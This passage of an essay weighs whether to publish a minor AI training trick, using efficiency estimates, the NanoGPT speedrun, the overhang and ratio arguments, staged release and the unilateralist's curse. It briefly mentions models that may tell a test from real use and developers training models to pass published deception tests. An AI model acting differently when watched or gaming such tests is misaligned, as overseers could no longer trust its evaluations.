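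They then extrapolated to the amount of compute developers used in 2023 and reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributed a factor of 352. Developers had also put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more training data, and correcting that balance contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88%.

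About 96 independent gains of 1% would together produce the remaining factor of 2.6. By this estimate, a decade of well-known refinements equals roughly a hundred results like the researcher's.

The evidence for this account is weak, though. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho complained that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. An earlier version by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total improvement of 6,930 times, twice the current figure, though the share due to the big changes was almost the same. The reconstruction also leaves out improvements that developers kept private, which probably include many small ones.

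If the account is roughly right, it affects the choice of G. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a developer that changed nothing except the size of its transformers would therefore seem to improve its algorithms by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, and not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

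The researcher's gain is 1% of the compute of a modern transformer, so it should be compared with growth measured against modern transformers. That supports using the lower values of G, which put the ceiling nearer to two days than to one. Improvements in data are a reason to use higher values of G, and so a lower ceiling, because they also help modern transformers and Ho thought they explained much of the recent progress.

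Small gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over their LSTM. With all the changes in place, the improvement was 7.9-fold, which is about a third less on a logarithmic scale. If the researcher's saving overlapped with other methods to the same extent, her result would be worth at most 0.9 days instead of 1.3.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, avoids this problem. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters on eight chips and try to reach a fixed loss as fast as possible. They publish the details of every record, and others build on them, so each new record measures what a change adds to the tricks already in use. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of Gundlach's team, found that most records in the competition's medium-sized track beat the previous one by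 a modest factor. Since GPT-2 came out in 2019, the speedrun's progress works out to about 1.6 times a year. Together with fivefold growth in compute, that would put the ceiling for a 1% gain at 1.7 days.

Small gains can add up to a lot when everyone can see and combine them. The medium-sized track made most of its progress in essentially one step, when contestants brought over the improvements from the smaller track. Publishing one more small trick adds to a collection that others can adopt all at once.

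But some of the gains may not help a frontier developer at all. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, warned that certain tricks probably won't work on larger models. One record became 9% faster just because someone updated PyTorch, the software library contestants use.

Byrnes similarly argued that engineers have to redo optimisations for particular chips and training setups whenever the hardware changes, and that this work can't keep improving efficiency forever because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. If the researcher's saving is of this kind, it may be obsolete before AI becomes dangerous, regardless of who knows about it. Adding the yearly chance of obsolescence to h accounts for this in the formula.

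Byrnes also quoted a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei on the improvements that frontier companies regularly find. Amodei called a 1.2-fold improvement small, a 2-fold improvement medium and a 10-fold improvement very large. Even the small one equals 18 gains of 1% and would be worth at most about 25 days.

### Effects the formula leaves out

The formula covers only a single shift of 1%, but one result can lead to others. If each result leads on average to half of another of the same size, the total gain is twice the original. Her paper might have this effect if it drew attention to a neglected part of training, but many small changes probably lead to no further results.

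A larger omission is that AI systems may speed up AI research. If doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of progress makes the next one faster. Ho found that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. He leaned towards thinking that progress wouldn't accelerate in this way, because many improvements help only in larger training runs, so researchers need more chips as well as more ideas.

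In the simplest runaway model, described earlier with Conjecture's argument, a 1% boost brings the end date forward by 1% of the time left. With three years left, that is 11 days, about eight times the 1.3-day ceiling. Even a temporary head start could have a lasting effect, because the better AI would do extra research before anyone else found the result. The model probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that AI research depends only on how good AI already is. Research also depends on people and chip factories, which don't speed up in step with the models.

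Feedback also means that a gain of the same size saves less time if it comes later, because progress is faster by then. If AI-led research made effective compute grow a thousandfold in a year, a 1% gain would be worth about half a day.

The formula also leaves out a result's effect on investment. A 1% drop in the cost of training doesn't attract more money to AI, but a spectacular product can attract a great deal. Two people in the debate over RLHF tried to express that effect as an amount of time.

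### What people have guessed

Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that it varies by about 50% between years, with half of that variation due to how well products do. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he thought was plausible because ChatGPT was the most successful AI product so far.

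Paul Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he withdrew the objection when he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment might bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He also guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks overall, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

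Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

The formula gives 3 to 7 days for a 2% to 5% increase in effective compute, close to Christiano's guess for one year of extra investment. The two estimates aren't independent, because both convert a percentage into time by assuming a growth rate. Most of the uncertainty is in the percentage. Another commenter thought Habryka's totals were inflated, since $50 billion from one technology company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment. That commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. If that were all AI investment, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase,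 worth about 25 days by the formula.

Christiano also estimated the effect of his own work in a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after posting it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during that time and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called these wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

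By the formula, three or four gains of 1% would together be worth 4.4 days if every developer adopted them and nobody else would have supplied them. Very few tricks probably come close to that maximum, since it would be strange if four years of influential work had made no more difference than a few minor training tricks. Christiano believed that others would have developed RLHF, so his estimate presumably already accounts for replacement.

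### What a day is worth

A 70-minute delay would avert about 10,600 expected deaths if each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the invented assumption used earlier. But this estimate also assumes that every day of preparation is equally useful.

Christiano thinks some days matter much more than others. He wrote in the same footnote that getting a wake-up call like ChatGPT a week earlier was "not a major cost", partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI. He expects most effective safety work to come late, because researchers will then be able to study deception in models capable of it.

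Suppose he is right that a day in the last year before dangerous AI is worth five of today's. If the 1% result is published now, the world could lose days worth as much as today's or days worth five times as much, depending on why the later days are more valuable.

Later days may be worth more because researchers will have more advanced systems to study. In that case, publication takes away less valuable days, because developers get past today's models 1.3 days sooner and then spend as long as they would have anyway on each later generation. Alternatively, later days may be worth more because more safety researchers will have finished their training and governments will have had longer to pass laws. Publication brings the dangerous date forward while those people work at the same pace, so they lose the last 1.3 days, which are the more valuable ones.

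Suppose the researcher stays silent and another group finds her trick in the final year. Developers then gain 1% and pass through the nearly dangerous systems 1.3 days faster. Dangerous AI arrives on the same date as if she had published, so the formula gives a delay of zero. But the world gets 1.3 more days with today's systems and 1.3 fewer with the nearly dangerous ones, which are the most worth studying. If a day with those is worth five of today's, the net loss is about 5.4 of today's days.

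This is Christiano's overhang argument on a very small scale, and it doesn't require an abrupt jump in capabilities. It depends entirely on his reason for valuing late days. If they are valuable because of when they fall on the calendar, nothing is lost when the date is unchanged. If nobody else finds the trick before AI becomes dangerous, she gains 1.3 days by withholding it, whichever reason is right.

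The higher value of late days is therefore a better reason to withhold a result found late than one found now. With a month to go and an h of 1, there is a 92% chance that nobody else finds the result in time. Withholding it could then gain up to 30 hours, all of them valuable, compared with 1.6 hours for the same result three years earlier. That assumes developers would have used the result within the month. They took longer than a month to use Muon in a large model, even though its expected gain was far more than 1%.

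## What silence costs, and whether to decide by case or by rule

Withholding a minor result probably gains hours at most, so even modest harm from silence could outweigh the gain. Silence does the least harm when the result only makes training more efficient. It does more harm when the research also helps people make AI safe, and most of the argument about silence concerns research of that kind.

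### What safety research loses

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan set out the basic case for publishing. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people who build on each other's work. Newcomers and people with few contacts can read public papers but never see privately circulated ones. Researchers who expect strangers to read their work check it more carefully, and those strangers may spot mistakes or suggest next steps. Academics need papers for their careers, and safety organisations need them to persuade funders that the work is serious.

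Papers also attract recruits. A commenter at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics in machine learning will publish something anyway, so a paper that draws one of them into interpretability takes effort away from capabilities research. Another commenter worried about publishing to gain prestige, because capability researchers will most admire the safety work that helps them.

Some of Leake's critics thought secrecy would damage people's thinking as well as their communication. One feared that researchers too scared to discuss a topic would become too scared to think about it. Another noted that someone afraid to test an idea may keep overrating it. The university researcher could make the same mistake by guarding a 1% saving that would have disappeared in a well-tuned comparison.

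A critic of MIRI's nondisclosure policy, who had spent much of a career around secrets, argued that such policies slow the secret-keeper's allies more than its opponents. Allies have to work out what they may tell whom, whereas a large company that obtains a secret can spread it internally at once. The critic also expected donors and possible recruits to lose interest in an organisation that shows them nothing.

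*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* recommended caution, but its author later partly retracted the advice. The author had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous, and had made less progress because of trying so hard never to advance capabilities, even indirectly. Neel Nanda had argued in the comments that such fears make newcomers anxious and likely to give up. He thought a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities.

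### What the public learns

In 2023 Paul Christiano explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* why he was encouraging ARC Evals, a group that tested what language models could do, to publish more of its findings. He mainly meant tests of agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. He was also willing to share details of an agent's design that slightly improved on the state of the art, if testers couldn't easily separate them from the results.

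Christiano argued that developers who underestimate a model may protect it too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react to what AI can do. Test results mostly inform people outside the field, because those who advance AI already know from daily work what the models can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI. He had supported the testing project from the start, but said this was because he already held these views.

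He put the harm so low partly because of the overhang argument described earlier. He guessed that speeding AI up by a day through better agents would give back half a day later, when each day would be worth two of today's, so the gain would cancel the loss. He was open to replacing the half with any figure from 0 to 0.9. At 0 the world would lose the full day, and at 0.9 it would gain a net 0.8 of a day.

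Christiano thought this argument applied less to making language models more efficient, as the 1% saving does. The public would also learn almost nothing from the researcher's paper about what AI can do.

Leake tentatively took the opposite view, that telling people AI is powerful inspires some to build it, and that this harm outweighs the good of frightening others because one sufficiently capable builder could kill everyone. Neither side had measured how people react. Christiano accepted that a major incident could influence policy more than published tests, and the developers' pauses in 2026 followed an incident.

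Publishing the tests themselves has a drawback that Christiano's argument doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers might train their models to pass any published test for deception, so researchers should keep some tests unpublished.

### The ratio argument

Safety researchers are a small share of the field, so their silence can slow capabilities only slightly but could slow safety research a great deal. One of Leake's critics assumed that more than ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that both groups are equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities full time, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. If they all stopped publishing instead, they would prevent only some fraction of that speedup, even if their silence halved the speed of safety research.

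Older headcounts suggest an even more lopsided ratio. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put it at about 300 to 1, based on a guess that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* estimated from 2022 data that 76 to 536 people worked full time on technical AI safety, with a mean of 196. But most people in machine learning aren't trying to build very powerful AI. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 staff, or 1 in 57, were on the team working on alignment for more capable systems.

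Christiano's model, which *The Security Mindset* quotes, multiplies the three guesses described earlier from the discussion of Conjecture's essay. He guessed that safety researchers make up 1% or 10% of the field, that they speed up capabilities 10% as much as they would by working on them directly, and that speeding up capabilities by a month is 10 times as bad as losing a month of safety research. If they make up 1% of the field, advancing safety research by a month also advances capabilities by 43 minutes, which is as bad as losing about seven hours of safety research. If they make up 10%, it is as bad as losing three days.

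Publishing a tested training trick speeds up AI far more than average safety work does. By the formula in the previous section, publishing the 1% saving with strong evidence and code would speed up AI by an expected 70 minutes. If A is 1%, the whole safety field would take seven weeks to speed up AI that much by accident. If C is 10, a paper that included the trick would have to advance safety research by nearly 12 hours to make up for it. For a field of 196 people, that is about 95 days of one person's work. A useful safety paper might save its readers that much time, but the trick alone would not.

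*The Security Mindset* adapts the model to a single publication. It asks how many people will use the work for safety and how many for capabilities, how much progress each group will make, and how good or bad that progress will be. The post admits that solid numbers are nearly impossible to find and that "intuitions attached to important ideas are rarely honest, let alone correct".

People who reject the ratio argument reply that some safety work has helped capabilities far more than the number of people doing it would suggest. Their main example is RLHF. The critic who made the ratio argument doubted that example, but thought that people worried about safety may well have sped AI up considerably by working directly on capabilities.

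Both sides could be right about the average and still disagree about what to publish. Suppose that B is 1% for 99 safety projects and 901% for the hundredth. The average is still 10%, but the hundredth project does 90% of the harm. Withholding only that project would avoid most of the harm and lose 1% of the safety work, if all the projects were equally useful for safety.

Someone would have to recognise that project in advance, but a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought researchers would often learn only years later whether an insight had helped alignment or capabilities more. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the same insights were likely to be useful for both. If so, the projects that did little for capabilities may have done little for safety too, and withholding the hundredth project would lose much more than 1% of the safety work.

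### Publishing by degrees

Researchers can also limit who sees a result. Hobbhahn and Chan describe four levels of publication, with a larger audience at each step:

1. The researcher sends a private document to a small circle of people she trusts to keep it confidential.
2. She posts it on LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum, which probably have the highest share of readers who care about alignment of any public site.
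3. She posts a preprint, which academics generally require before they count something as research.
4. She submits it to a conference, which brings more prestige and a wider audience.

They suggest initially placing work that could help capabilities a lot at the first level, and publishing low-risk work widely. A researcher can move up a level later, but she can't take a paper back once people have downloaded it. The levels aren't entirely reliable, because a forum post that goes viral can reach more people than a conference paper.

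The right level depends on the kind of work. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that fundamental insights into how networks work carried the most risk, because they could lead to new designs or training methods. They thought techniques for detecting what a model has learned carried less risk, and that another example of something researchers already knew about carried very little.

Nate Soares, then at MIRI, said the ideal would be a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promised not to use it to improve capabilities. Building one would take more coordination than anyone had managed. Secrets also become harder to keep as a group grows, as Conjecture's figures on leaks showed.

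Gradual release makes sense when a wider audience includes more people who will use the work for safety. The researcher's 1% saving has no safety value of its own, so widening the audience adds no safety benefit. A trusted circle of safety researchers could make their experiments 1% cheaper. On a forum, some readers work for frontier developers, and one sentence may be enough for them to try the change. A preprint would reach many more engineers, and a conference paper would give them another reason to believe the result. Each wider release would help her career more but also speed up AI more.

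The first level could still help her, because one trusted colleague could check whether the gain is real, and if it isn't, she has nothing to withhold.

### One decision or a rule

A researcher can judge each result separately or adopt a rule, such as never publishing training improvements. *The Security Mindset* described how people can tell themselves that an idea might matter for alignment while they are developing it, and then, when they want to publish it, that it probably isn't very good. A rule chosen in advance makes it harder for a researcher to fool herself this way, because it doesn't depend on what she believes about the idea at the time.

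Deciding by rule also saves effort. If she is one of 196 equally productive safety researchers, a week spent deciding sets the field back about 51 minutes. If C is 10, publishing a trick with an expected effect of six minutes (the earlier figure for an unknown author with thin evidence) does about as much harm as losing an hour of safety research. A week of deliberation would then do nearly as much harm as making the wrong choice.

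A shared norm can have a much larger effect than one person's silence. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter thought that almost no individual explains even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities, but that publishing norms could change the speed of progress by about 10%. Over three years, a 10% slowdown would add about four months. Another commenter agreed that norms might matter that much, but expected the proposed ones to do more harm by slowing interpretability research.

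A norm can also make each person's silence more effective, because fewer others will supply the same result. In the earlier formula, with three years to go and every developer ready to adopt the saving, withholding it gains 1.6 hours if the yearly rate of rediscovery or substitution is 1. If half the people who would have supplied it also stay silent and don't use it, the rate falls to 0.5 and the gain rises to about seven hours. But a norm among worried academics would hardly change the rate if most people likely to find the saving are engineers at frontier developers, who would use it at once.

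A norm against sharing training methods would also be unpopular. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority, 59%, supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. Only 17% of those invited took part, and the survey dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed.

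A rule strict enough to stop every dangerous result would also stop many harmless papers. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted was sceptical of applying new moral rules to complicated publication decisions and thought that people should publish almost all interpretability research.

Some rules achieve little even when people follow them. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers may protect its commercial lead, but in the formula, delaying publication changes nothing if developers still have time to adopt the result before AI becomes dangerous. If dangerous AI is three years away, a researcher who waits six months to publish her 1% saving probably gains no time.

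Experience is a poor guide to when to make an exception. Hobbhahn and Chan describe the impact of research as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few findings account for most of it. Someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe. If one major result in five does serious harm and minor results never do, publishing a thousand minor results would not show how risky the major ones are.

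Heavy tails are also a reason not to treat every result alike. If a few papers cause most of the harm, a rule that withholds everything loses the benefits of many papers while preventing almost no additional harm. A group could instead publish small results by default and review anything above a set size, such as a 10% saving. That would let the 1% saving through, but also a hundred others like it, which together would matter a great deal.

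### When several groups hold the same result

If several groups have found the same trick, any one of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too much publication even if every group cares only about the common good. Each group estimates how good or bad publication would be, some estimates are too high, and the group with the highest estimate publishes.

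In their model, each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a group publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, a single group has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that all four of four groups correctly stay silent is 0.84 multiplied by itself four times, or about 50%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

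| Groups with the result | Chance that one publishes if the true value is −0.1 | If it is −1 | If it is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% | 21% |

When several groups hold a slightly harmful result, one of them will almost certainly publish it, though the harm is small. This unilateralist's curse is weaker if the groups' errors aren't independent. Four groups that have read the same arguments may make the same mistake, so the chance that at least one publishes is closer to the chance for a single group.

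If a researcher thinks publication is harmful, her silence still may not matter. Her decision determines whether the result comes out only if every other group that has it stays silent. If there are three other groups and the result's true value is −1, the chance of that is 60%. With ten other groups, it is 18%. She may do more good by finding the most optimistic group and persuading it not to publish, as Szilard tried to do with Joliot-Curie.

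A researcher who is inclined to publish should ask why nobody else has. Others may not have the result, or she may have overestimated its benefits more than anyone else who has it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious she should be in a version of the model where good and bad results are equally common. If a typical error in estimating a result's value is 1, each of two groups should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

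They also suggested that the groups could share their reasons, take a vote or leave the decision to one member. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publishing, although they didn't recommend it. But asking other groups about a secret training trick may give it away, so she could instead imagine how they would vote and publish only if she expects a majority to agree.

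The bias reverses when any one person can block publication. If four reviewers each have a veto over a paper whose true value is +1, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. An organisation that requires several people to approve every paper may therefore publish too little.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that a general rule against acting alone would be one more obstacle to progress. It argues that people who want to stop something should therefore point to its specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that mavericks have often done good, and that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. But they thought scientists may now have little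 bias towards conformity, because science rewards originality. That seems true of machine learning, where a researcher gains a paper by publishing and usually gains nothing by staying silent.

Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. He thought the curse mattered most for new technologies with weak regulation and a small chance of disaster, and gave future AI as an example of all three. A developer will test whether the 1% saving works, but nobody checks at a later stage whether faster progress is a good idea.

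Christiano took consensus into account when he argued for sharing test results. He thought small groups shouldn't act alone against the general view of a risk, but he believed most AI safety researchers supported him. He said he would have been more doubtful if a majority had opposed him.

The result of an imagined vote depends on who votes. If only groups that have found the 1% saving can vote, the 2019 survey suggests that most would favour sharing at least a description of the method, unless they wanted to keep it for commercial reasons. Researchers who share Leake's fears would probably vote against. Bostrom and colleagues noted a moral case for including everyone the decision affects, which could mean almost everybody for a result that speeds up AI, but they left open who should get a vote.
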